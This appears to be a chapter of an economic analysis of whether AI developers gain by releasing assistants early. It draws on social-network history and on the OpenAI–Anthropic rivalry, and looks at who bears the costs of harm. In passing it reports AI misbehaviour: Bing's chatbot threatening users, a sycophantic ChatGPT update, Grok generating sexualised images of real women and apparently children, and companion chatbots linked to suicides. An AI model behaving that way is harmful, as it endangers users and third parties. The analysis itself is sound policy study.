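Some developers argue that early release makes AI safer in the long run. Nobody can foresee every fault, they say, so it is better to find faults now, while they do limited damage, than all at once in a much more powerful system. Gradual release also gives schools, employers and governments time to adapt. OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment.

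Microsoft's first Bing chatbot shows how a company can learn from its users. In February 2023, Microsoft opened it to people on a waiting list, and in long conversations it declared its love for a journalist and threatened other users. Microsoft had not expected people to talk to it for so long. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions, and the public incidents had warned other developers about long conversations. The episode embarrassed Microsoft but seems to have done little lasting harm.

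The argument holds only if the harm is small and reversible and the lessons still apply to the next model. Choi and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans (2025), who found that whether it is best to delay AI adoption depends on how people learn about its harms and whether they can undo them. The argument therefore gets weaker as models improve. It supports releasing a clumsy chatbot to learn from it, but not releasing a system that can break into well-defended computers, because discovering that system's faults through public use can cause serious harm.

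The main objection is that a developer can learn much of the same from far fewer people. Suppose that 10,000 people each have five conversations a day with a new assistant for 60 days, or 3 million in total. Compare this with a public release that leads to a billion conversations a day:

| How often the fault occurs | Chance that it occurs in the trial | Cases on the first day of public release |
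|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3% | 10 |

The trial would almost certainly reveal the common faults, with a small fraction of the harm a public release would cause. A public release is much more likely to reveal very rare faults, which matters if a single case can be catastrophic, but the developer would then learn about the fault by letting the catastrophe happen.

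A firm deciding whether to release should count in L only what it would learn from public use beyond what it could learn from a trial. In the invented example for the release inequality, L was $10 million and the firm released if it expected to pay less than about 37% of the harm. If the firm would learn four-fifths as much from a trial, L falls to $2 million and the threshold to 34%. The threshold changes little because most of the firm's gain comes from earning money sooner and getting ahead of its rival.

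Trials do miss some things. Volunteers tend to be curious and well-informed, and few are criminals or in a mental health crisis. A developer can partly make up for this by choosing ordinary users at random and paying experts to attack the model, or by starting with organisations that will use it for defence, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But a 60-day trial can't show how an assistant affects people who rely on it for two years. Public release would also take two years to reveal this, and by then many more people would rely on the assistant.

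A larger trial also doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tested its sycophantic update on a small group of users.

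## Social networks: when users come because other users are there

People join a social network mainly to reach each other, so it doesn't work well for someone whose friends all use a different one, as a search engine would. Although this direct network effect should make a lead in users far more valuable than it was in search, Friendster, the first social network to become famous, lost almost its entire American lead in about three years.

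### How a market tips

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled markets where people buy at most one brand and value it more if it has more users. A simplified version shows how well this protects a leader. Suppose there are two networks, and a person values each at its quality plus b times its share of users. If the leader's share is s, the newcomer's is 1 − s, and the newcomer wins a user only if its quality is higher by more than

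**b(2s − 1)**

(Here s is a share of users. In the release inequality it was the share of the harm that the firm pays for.)

If b is $10 a month and the leader has 80% of users, those users are worth $8 a month to someone joining, while the newcomer's 20% are worth $2. The newcomer's product therefore has to be better by more than $6 a month. If b is $1, it only has to be better by more than 60 cents a month.

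| Leader's share | Quality lead the newcomer needs if b = $10 | If b = $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $2 | $0.20 |
| 80% | $6 | $0.60 |
| 95% | $9 | $0.90 |

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked how one of two equally good products first gets ahead. He imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both, but once many more drivers happen to be using one side, everyone moves to it. In his model, two types of people with different tastes arrive in random order, and each person chooses between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them.

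The same thing can happen with two networks. Suppose half of all new users think network A is better by $3 a month, the other half think the same of network B, and b is $10. New users join the network they prefer as long as neither has more than 65% of users. If A passes 65%, its extra users are worth more than $3, so even people who like B better join A, and the market tips. If b is $1, the extra users are never worth $3, so the market can't tip.

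Luck matters most at the start. If the first ten users follow their own tastes, the chance that seven or more choose the same network is about one in three. Among the first thousand users, a split that uneven almost never happens. This gives firms a reason to hurry into a new market, because a few early users can decide which network wins.

Katz and Shapiro found that if buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will in fact dominate. A leader can lose its advantage in the same way. If everyone starts to expect the newcomer to have 80% of users soon, the leader becomes the one that has to be better by $6.

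Some economists doubt that these effects are so powerful. Margolis and Stan Liebowitz argued that ownership and contracts can deal with many of the supposed problems. For example, a firm that owns a better network could pay people to join it early.

The model also assumes that people choose only one network. If they can use more than one, a newcomer only has to be worth the trouble of a second account, even if it is no better than the leader. Suppose half of the leader's users join the newcomer as well. The leader still reaches 80% of people, but the newcomer now reaches 60% instead of 20%. Someone who wants only one network will then choose the newcomer if it is better by more than $2, rather than $6. If everybody uses both, the leader no longer has an advantage from its size.

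Making the products compatible has the same effect, as when customers of different telephone companies can call each other. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

### Friendster and MySpace

A few social networks, including Six Degrees and SocialNet, failed in the late 1990s. Friendster, which let people browse the profiles of their friends and their friends' friends, opened in March 2003. It had three million registered users by the autumn without spending anything on marketing, according to The New York Times' *Wallflower at the Web Party* (2006). Friendster's founder, Jonathan Abrams, turned down a $30 million offer from Google.

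Friendster couldn't cope with so many users, and its pages took up to 40 seconds to load. In a class review from that autumn, kept by MIT OpenCourseWare, a student reported waits of 30 seconds to a minute. Most of the trouble came from Friendster's decision to show people only the profiles of those connected to them through a short chain of acquaintances. MySpace, which started that autumn, let anyone look at any profile, which was much easier to run.

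Friendster's staff had ideas for new features, including pages for fans of particular bands, but adding them would have slowed the site further. The board spent much of its time on internet telephony, foreign languages and what Google or Yahoo might do. MySpace overtook Friendster around April 2004, according to Marketing Mag's *MySpace vs Friendster*. Friendster fixed its performance problems in the summer of 2006, and by September MySpace had more than 50 times as many American visitors. If the two sites had been the whole market, Friendster's first-mover share, k, would have been less than 2%.

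Abrams's explanation, in the Los Angeles Times' *Friendster founder on the rise and fall of America's first big social* (2009), was that MySpace's website "just worked and Friendster's didn't". He had an interest in saying so, because the board had replaced him as chief executive in April 2004 and he blamed his successors for making the technology worse. MySpace also gave users more freedom, while Friendster deleted the profiles of people who posted pictures of their dogs. But former employees and investors give much the same account of the slow site, so quality, in the basic sense of whether the product worked, probably decided this contest.

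Friendster's lead was also smaller than it looked. Its three million registered users equaled about 1% of the American population, so almost no one had to leave Friendster to join MySpace. Netscape's early lead had been weak for the same reason.

Network effects can also speed up a decline. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) studies how departures spread. Suppose people leave a site once they have fewer than three friends on it. One departure can leave someone else with only two friends, so that person leaves too and may drive out others. If a site gets slower or a redesign annoys people, they need more friends there to make staying worthwhile, so more of them leave.

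Suppose people leave a social network when they have too few friends on it. Garcia and colleagues calculated how many friends people would have to need for 80% of users to leave. The number was about 10 for Facebook and the blogging site LiveJournal, but more than 60 for Friendster and Orkut, an early Google network. So two networks that failed or declined were more tightly knit than two that succeeded, which suggests that having many connected users doesn't save a service once it is too much trouble to use. Facebook may look too fragile in this comparison because its data came from a partial sample, but the data for Friendster and LiveJournal were nearly complete.

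Friendster lasted longer in Southeast Asia, where most of its remaining users lived. Its worldwide collapse began in 2009, after technical problems and a redesign, while Facebook was growing fast. Garcia and colleagues roughly estimate that it had 58 million active users when the collapse began. By June 2010 it had about 10 million, and it closed as a social network in 2011.

### Facebook, one college at a time

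Mark Zuckerberg wrote the first version of Facebook in about a week and opened it to Harvard students in February 2004, as Tabak reported in *Hundreds Register for New Facebook Website*. Two weeks later it had more than 4,300 members, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Zuckerberg then added Columbia, Stanford and Yale, each of which took about three hours to set up. People could see profiles only at their own university. The site then had just under 7,500 users, and its server space cost about $85 a month, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Facebook Expands Beyond Harvard*. Columbia students already had a similar site with more features.

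Opening one college at a time made the network useful even with few users. If 5,000 people join a network at a university with 6,000 students, each of them can reach 83% of their fellow students. If the same 5,000 were spread evenly across 600 universities of that size, each university would have about eight users, and the network would be almost useless. The formula uses a network's share of the people someone wants to reach, not its share of the whole market.

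Facebook had about 200,000 users by May 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Newfangled Networking* (2004). Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found in *Social Media and Mental Health* that by September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had an average of 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. Facebook didn't open to the general public until September 2006.

By then MySpace had two and a half times as much traffic as Google, according to The Seattle Times' *Room for 54 million in MySpace* (2006). But its size did little for MySpace at a college where almost everyone had a Facebook profile, and Facebook overtook it in the United States in 2009. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* cites this contest as an example of how a company that gets ahead, perhaps partly by chance, can lock in a market. That fits Facebook's later dominance better than its victory over MySpace, because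 MySpace had been far ahead.

Local density seems to be the best explanation for Facebook's rise, although the site also had to load properly. Admitting colleges gradually allowed for both, because it kept the number of users within what the servers could handle. Braghieri and colleagues list three likely reasons for the gradual opening: limited server capacity, a wish to seem exclusive, and a wish to keep users among people they knew offline.

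None of these reasons had to do with safety. Still, Facebook's early history shows that a staged release doesn't have to give up the advantage of being early. Facebook took two and a half years to open fully, but at each college it quickly became the network most students used.

### Google's two attempts

Google launched Buzz, a service for sharing short updates, on February 9, 2010. Facebook already had hundreds of millions of users, so Google needed to give newcomers someone to talk to. It put Buzz inside its email service, Gmail, and automatically connected users with the people they emailed most. Within days, Google reported "tens of millions" of users (Seattle Met, *Brewing Over Buzz*, 2010).

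This shortcut also harmed users' privacy, because Buzz made the lists of their frequent contacts public by default. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that Google hadn't adequately told users about this. People complained that Buzz had revealed their contact with ex-spouses, patients, employers and competitors. The FTC also alleged that even people who clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" could be enrolled in some features.

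Google had tested Buzz on more than 20,000 employees but skipped its usual trial with their friends and families, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*. The employees were probably unlikely to notice the problem with revealing the people they emailed most, since at work many of those people would have been colleagues, whose names revealed nothing private. A few hundred outside testers might well have found the problem within days.

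Google quickly replaced the automatic connections with suggestions, but people had already seen the information those connections exposed. It later paid $8.5 million to settle a class action, according to *Google Buzz Privacy Complaint Settled with FTC* (Boulton, 2011). Even if Buzz had only 20 million users, that comes to about 43 cents per user. Google's settlement with the FTC also required independent privacy audits for 20 years. Google announced the end of Buzz in October 2011.

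Haste caused the scandal but may not have caused the failure. Google+, which opened by invitation in June 2011, avoided the main mistake by letting people sort their contacts into "circles" and choose who saw each post. Google linked it to Gmail and YouTube, and hundreds of millions of people ended up with accounts, but most of their friends were posting on Facebook. In January 2012 the average user spent about three minutes a month on Google+, compared with more than seven hours on Facebook. Google closed the consumer version in April 2019, after admitting that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds.

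Google+ had distribution and a product that worked, but it had no local density, meaning groups of friends who were all active on it. People could use it alongside another network for free, but this multi-homing didn't help much, because someone who tries a new network and gets no replies to their posts will soon stop posting. Distribution worked better for Internet Explorer because a browser was useful even to people whose friends all used Navigator.

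### The harms that didn't cost users

Friendster's users knew straight away that the site was slow, and Buzz's users found out within days that it had exposed their contacts. Facebook may have done a different kind of harm, which took much longer to discover.

Braghieri and colleagues used Facebook's gradual opening to colleges as a natural experiment. They combined the dates on which 775 colleges got access with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change at colleges whose access had stayed the same. Facebook's arrival worsened their index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This was equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

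The results fit the idea that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was especially strong among students who might feel left out, such as those living off campus. The study covers only college students and an early version of Facebook, relies on self-reports, and doesn't weigh the harm against the benefits of keeping in touch with friends.

The study appeared 18 years after Facebook's launch, although its survey data end in 2008. A staged release can therefore produce good evidence of a harm without protecting anyone, if nobody looks at the evidence in time to act on it. As the site kept growing, Facebook monitored whether its servers could handle the load. A student who felt a little worse each term could not easily trace that to a website.

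Friendster may have had fewer users because it was cautious. Abrams said letting minors join hadn't occurred to him "for the legal and safety reasons", and he accepted that MySpace's younger audience could have contributed to its success.

Network effects also keep people on a service after they learn that it harms them. Suppose the leader has 80% of users and b is $10. Someone realises that the leader does them $4 of harm a month that an otherwise identical rival wouldn't. Moving alone would cost them $6 in lost contacts, more than the $4 of harm they would avoid, so they stay. If everyone moved together, each would gain $4, but nobody can arrange that alone. Strong network effects can encourage early release because they make a lead more valuable and reduce the number of customers a firm loses over the harm it does.

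### Whether assistants have network effects

Most people use an assistant alone, and it answers them just as well if nobody they know has one. For this reason, Asoni and colleagues thought network effects were weak in generative AI. In the model, b would then be close to zero, and a late developer with a slightly better product could win users from a much larger rival.

In a May 2025 survey by Asoni and colleagues, 80% of the organisations that answered the question were multi-homing, meaning they used more than one AI model, and 38% used at least four. The proportion using more than one ranged from 69% in manufacturing to 91% in technology. But the survey went to the mailing list of a Harvard institute devoted to digital technology, and only 0.5% of the people contacted completed it, so the figures probably overstate how common multi-homing is elsewhere. An organisation can also use four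 models while each of its employees uses only one.

Little is known about direct network effects among AI assistants, and most of it is inferred from how the features work rather than measured. When someone shares a link to a ChatGPT conversation, the recipient can read it without becoming a user, so sharing works more like an advertisement than like a telephone network. Group chats, which OpenAI added in November 2025, come closer to a network effect because they give people a reason to use the same assistant as their friends or colleagues.

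Even so, the group may be very small. If four members of a team of five keep their shared work in one assistant, the fifth has a good reason to use it too, even if that assistant has only 5% of the market. Another team may choose a different one. Group features could make it valuable to reach each workplace early, as Facebook reached each college, without tipping the whole market towards one developer. Researchers could test this conjecture fairly easily by checking whether people are more likely to keep using an assistant after their colleagues join.

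Companion apps mostly involve one person talking to an artificial friend or partner, although they look social. A user's attachment to a companion discourages switching to another app, and would do so just as strongly if the app had no other users. Some apps have an indirect network effect, because users create characters for others to talk to, and more users mean more characters. The more important similarity with Facebook may be the risk of slow harm to mental health.

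Outside developers are another possible source of indirect effects. OpenAI has tried to attract them with a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, opened in January 2024, and apps that run inside ChatGPT, announced in October 2025. If developers write for the most popular assistant first, its lead becomes more valuable.

So far, though, much of this work isn't tied to one assistant. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A tool built to the standard can work with any assistant that supports it. Katz and Shapiro described the same situation with stereos, where any brand could play the same records, so buyers didn't care how many people owned a particular brand.

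Agents that deal with other agents could produce the strongest network effects, but they are also where there is the least evidence. One person's assistant might arrange a meeting with a colleague's assistant, or negotiate a refund with a shop's. If that worked better between assistants from the same developer, people would want the assistant that everybody else had, and b could become large. If agents communicate through email, ordinary websites or open standards, b will stay small.

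Developers will partly decide whether their assistants work with one another. Compatibility suits them while none is sure of winning. Farrell and Klemperer argue that incompatibility is often more profitable for a dominant firm, even when it is inefficient, and that firms probably choose it too often. A developer whose assistant became dominant might therefore stop supporting shared standards or keep its best features for its own agents. Rivals that expect this have a reason to release early, even if network effects are weak today, because they need enough users before a dominant developer restricts compatibility.

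## How much of its lead the first popular assistant kept

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training a chatbot called Claude and decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Because Anthropic could have gone first, the two firms' records since then are the closest thing to a direct test of the first-mover share, k, for AI assistants.

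ChatGPT was the first popular assistant, but other chatbots came earlier. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and few people remember it. In Golder and Tellis's terms, ChatGPT was an early leader, and early leaders in their study usually did much better than pioneers.

### The decision to wait

Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to keep testing Claude internally. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune but feared it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The race began anyway, and Amodei told Perrigo he suspected waiting had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

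Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later called it "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported.

In return, Amodei believes, the world gained a few months. If releasing Claude would have started the race at once, the gain was the roughly three months until ChatGPT came out. But some people in the AI safety community have suggested that OpenAI's staff saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response. This is hearsay, and one person who suggested it gave it only about a 30% chance. If it is true, Anthropic's restraint gained less than three months and possibly nothing. In Choi and colleagues' model, too, a rumour alone can start a race.

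Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma and complained that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. In the example with k at 0.8, a firm that waits while its rival releases earns about half what it would have by releasing too. Anthropic has done much better than that by some measures and no better by others.

### Users and revenue

The table's last column shows OpenAI's share of the two firms' combined total. A share of one half would mean OpenAI had no lead left.

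| Measure | Date | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Claude or Anthropic | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it | February 2026 | 44% | 6% | 88% |
| Monthly users worldwide | May 2026 | 1.1 billion | 245 million | 82% |
| Quarterly revenue | April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 37% |
| Quarterly revenue | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | 37% |
| Annualised revenue | End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | 41% |

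The survey figures come from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Digital Applied (2026) reported the monthly user counts, which are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

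Annualised revenue, or run rate, extrapolates recent sales to a whole year. OpenAI's figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Ehsan (2026) calculated Anthropic's in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October, but the company calculates this mainly by multiplying its last 28 days of usage fees by 13, so one strong month inflates it. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion.

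The two firms also count revenue differently. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead but probably doesn't explain all of it. OpenAI would have been ahead in either quarter only if applying its method to Anthropic's sales removed more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue.

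So k is more than 0.8 measured by users and about 0.4 measured by money. In the worked example, both developers release early when k is 0.8 and wait when it is 0.4.

Google opened its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, to the public in the same month that Claude came out. Sensor Tower estimates that at the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of assistant users worldwide, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Google's distribution probably explains why Gemini has more than twice as many users as Claude, since both were equally late. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes a consumer survey in which 73% of AI users with Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones. Amodei may therefore overestimate how much Anthropic lost among consumers by waiting, since Google would have put Gemini on Android phones anyway.

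ChatGPT's share of users has fallen quickly. Its share of app use dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data from the research firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026). ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 77% to 57% in about a year, according to Similarweb's web traffic estimates, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*.

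A product can lose share in a growing market without losing users. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* that total visits to AI websites had risen 70%. If the two sets of Similarweb figures cover roughly the same period, visits to ChatGPT still grew by about a quarter. Netscape's share fell in much the same way, as newcomers to the internet chose other browsers.

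### Why the most popular assistant earns less

Most ChatGPT users don't pay, as DW pointed out when the service had just over 900 million weekly users. OpenAI now has more than 100 million paying users, or roughly one in ten. Consumers bring in about half of its revenue. At the third-quarter rate, that half comes to $20 billion a year, or about $18 per monthly user.

Businesses' usage fees made up about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A company that pays Anthropic $100,000 a year brings in as much revenue as about 5,500 average ChatGPT users. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least that much, up from more than 950 a year earlier.

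Much of this spending seems to come from programming. An agent that writes and tests code for hours uses far more computing power than an assistant answering a few questions a day, and the customer pays for all of it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Even among consumers, Claude's smaller audience is the most likely to subscribe, according to EMARKETER's *Which AI Platforms Are Winning in 2026?*.

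A large audience can still pay off later, for example through advertising, but it hasn't yet made OpenAI profitable. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, compared with $567 million for Anthropic, though much of what both firms spend goes on developing future models. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors did not think ChatGPT's audience made OpenAI the more valuable company.

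### What a locked-in customer is worth

In their review of the economics of switching costs, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe a common pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs. Firms sell a product cheaply or give it away at first, then charge more once customers would find it a nuisance to leave.

The time and trouble of switching also limit how much more a firm can charge. Suppose two assistants are equally good, and a user would pay $100 to avoid switching between them. The firm that already has the user can charge a total of up to $100 more than its rival before the user leaves. Locking the user in is therefore worth at most $100, even if they stay for 20 years. If the product is free, the same $100 limits how many more advertisements the firm can show, or how much worse than the rival's its assistant can become.

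The limit is approximate. If competition leaves every firm some profit on each customer, the firm that wins the customer earns that profit too. But a rival that expects to lock the customer in itself may cover part of the cost of switching, perhaps by offering three free months.

This puts a ceiling on A, the later profit from being ahead. Suppose that releasing six months early wins a firm 10 million customers who would otherwise have chosen its rival. If switching would cost each customer $100, A is at most $1 billion. If earning money sooner and learning from use are worth another $100 million, the firm should wait if it expects to pay more than $1.1 billion for the extra harm. Suppose a new tool then cuts the switching cost to $20. A is now at most $200 million, and the firm should wait if it expects to pay more than $300 million. A firm that expected to pay $600 million for the harm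 would have released early before the tool existed, but would now wait.

The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic could win businesses more easily than consumers. Companies that build an assistant into their systems pay more to replace it, which ought to protect the early leader. But they also spend much more on it, so they gain more by moving. Here is an invented comparison, with a rival that offers equally good results for 10% less:

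| | Consumer | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the assistant | $20 a month | $100,000 a month |
| Saving from moving to the rival | $2 a month | $10,000 a month |
| Cost of moving | $100 | $30,000 |
| Time needed to recover the cost | 50 months | 3 months |

Switching costs the company 300 times what it costs the consumer, but the company recovers the money far sooner. It probably also employs someone to look for such savings. Most consumers never do the calculation, and users of a free assistant have no bill to reduce. They will switch only if the rival is clearly better or if someone presents it to them.

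### How easily customers move

Many consumers use more than one assistant. In the PYMNTS survey, 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini, so at least 20% used both for this. For learning and self-improvement, the figures were 70% and 60%, so at least 30% used both.

About 68% of ChatGPT's users visit no rival assistant, while Claude's users are the most likely to visit several, according to Aigazine. If that is right, a follower can grow by becoming many people's second assistant without taking them away from the leader. User counts would then overstate how far the leader and the follower divide the market, because they count people who use both twice.

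Among Americans who had recently used AI, the proportion who preferred ChatGPT fell 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, to 33.7%, while Gemini's rose 6.8 points to 18.2%, according to a YouGov survey in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. In three surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos in March and April 2026, Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise in weekly use, but the surveys covered only a month and the rise barely met the usual threshold for significance.

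Churn, the proportion of users who stop using a product in a given period, suggests that new users are weakly attached. Claude's churn rate was 36% in Apptopia's data, yet this tied for second-lowest among the apps compared in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%. More than half had left, but many of them had probably only tried it once or twice, so we can infer little from their leaving about someone who has used ChatGPT daily since 2022.

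ChatGPT's web users visit it 11.9 times a month, compared with 8.6 for Claude's. Similarweb attributes the difference to how long users have had ChatGPT. Habit may explain part of it, but so may selection, since the people who found ChatGPT least useful have had three years to stop using it.

What an assistant remembers about its user, such as their job and family, could make these habits harder to break, but users can move this memory fairly easily. In early 2026, both Anthropic and Google offered ways to import it from other assistants. With Anthropic's tool, users paste a prepared request into their old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about them, and then paste the answer into Claude. This doesn't require the old assistant's developer to cooperate, and some laws separately require companies to let people take their data elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published how many people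 use these tools, or whether those who do would have switched anyway. The tools also can't move a habit, such as opening ChatGPT without thinking about it.

Businesses face few contractual obstacles to switching assistants. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to those who sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would make switching harder when the technology itself does little to prevent it.

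The business shifted quickly in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 47%, from more than 140% in the second quarter, and OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled. The Straits Times credited OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, large price cuts and a greater focus on agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to its rivals', though he also mentioned claims that demand dips in the summer (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). These totals don't show how many customers replaced one firm's model with the other's. Some of the growth must have come from new customers, and some from companies that use both, as most of the organisations in Asoni and colleagues' survey did.

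### What the lead was worth

On one reading of this history, ChatGPT's early lead was never worth much. Its share fell as soon as good alternatives appeared, and a firm that had deliberately waited was earning more within four years. On this view, executives who rush to be first are making a mistake, as Golder and Tellis's data suggested.

An early lead can be valuable even if a rival later earns more. ChatGPT still has more users than any other assistant and brings in about $20 billion a year from consumers. Its early success also helped OpenAI raise enormous sums from investors, which it could spend on better models.

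The figures better fit a lead worth a lot among consumers and little among businesses, though the consumer lead has held up much better against Claude than against Gemini. It seems to protect OpenAI from a rival without distribution, but less so from a company that can put its assistant on every Android phone. If so, a small developer has more to lose by letting another small developer go first than by releasing at the same time as Google.

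A less comfortable reading is that Anthropic caught up by hurrying later. It released its programming agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that revenue surged when coding agents reached a critical level of ability, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already grown from $1 billion to $9 billion that year, and it more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic may therefore have lost one market by waiting and won another by moving quickly, in which case its success doesn't show that a company can be cautious without losing business.

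A company can move quickly without releasing early, and a research preview can be a form of staged release. Whether Anthropic gave up safety for speed in 2025 depends on how much harm a few more months of testing would have prevented. The decision in 2022 has to be judged the same way. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm Anthropic avoided by testing Claude for longer, so the commercial cost of that testing can't be compared with its benefit.

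No one can know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude first in 2022. With 50 employees, it might have become as famous as OpenAI did, or it might have struggled to serve its users, as Friendster did. OpenAI was larger and had Microsoft's backing, so it might have overtaken Claude within months, in which case Anthropic lost very little by waiting. Amodei's estimate deserves some weight because he knew what Anthropic could have launched, but he is also describing a sacrifice that reflects well on his company.

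Delaying a release would cost Anthropic much more today than in 2022, when it had no chatbot on sale and no customers to lose. By October 2026 it had committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power, much of which it must pay for whether or not customers use it. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic to be saying, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Anthropic has promised not to release models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, but when it made the first of those promises, it had far less money to gain by breaking them.

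## Who pays when a flawed assistant causes harm

Even a developer in a hurry will delay release if it expects to bear enough of the harm that releasing early would cause. It can bear its share of that harm, s in the release inequality, through lost users, a lower stock price, lawsuits, regulatory action, insurance or lost contracts. Assistants have been failing in public since early 2023, so there is now some record of how much each of these costs developers.

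### Users and investors

The largest loss followed a factual error that harmed no one. When Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, an advertisement showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Two days later, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion. By May, the shares were back above their price before the drop.

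Bard wasn't yet open to the public when Alphabet's shares fell, so investors are unlikely to have been worried about injured users. Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and Google seemed to be losing ground. A fall like this gives a company reason to check its advertisements, but also to release its assistant sooner.

Microsoft faced few consequences, though its chatbot behaved much worse. After Bing threatened users and declared its love for a journalist, Microsoft limited the length of conversations but began relaxing the limit within days. In March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users.

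The harm was far more serious in the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared nearly naked, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, British and European regulators opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. But on January 6, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors.

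Many of the women in the photographs had never used Grok, so they couldn't punish xAI by cancelling a subscription. Some of the people who made the images presumably came to Grok because it would produce them, so the flaw may even have attracted users.

Lawsuits haven't visibly driven people away from ChatGPT either. It grew from 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 to more than 900 million about a year later, while families were suing OpenAI over deaths.

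### Lawsuits over deaths

Character.AI, which offers AI companions, opened to the public in 2022. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. She said the chatbot had not directed him to a helpline, according to Fortune (2025). A judge let most of her claims proceed (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Character.AI later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

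Two months before Garcia sued, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The founders and early investors had therefore made much of their money before the first family went to court. Google was also a defendant, which suggests that hiring a startup's founders and licensing its technology doesn't always avoid the startup's legal risk.

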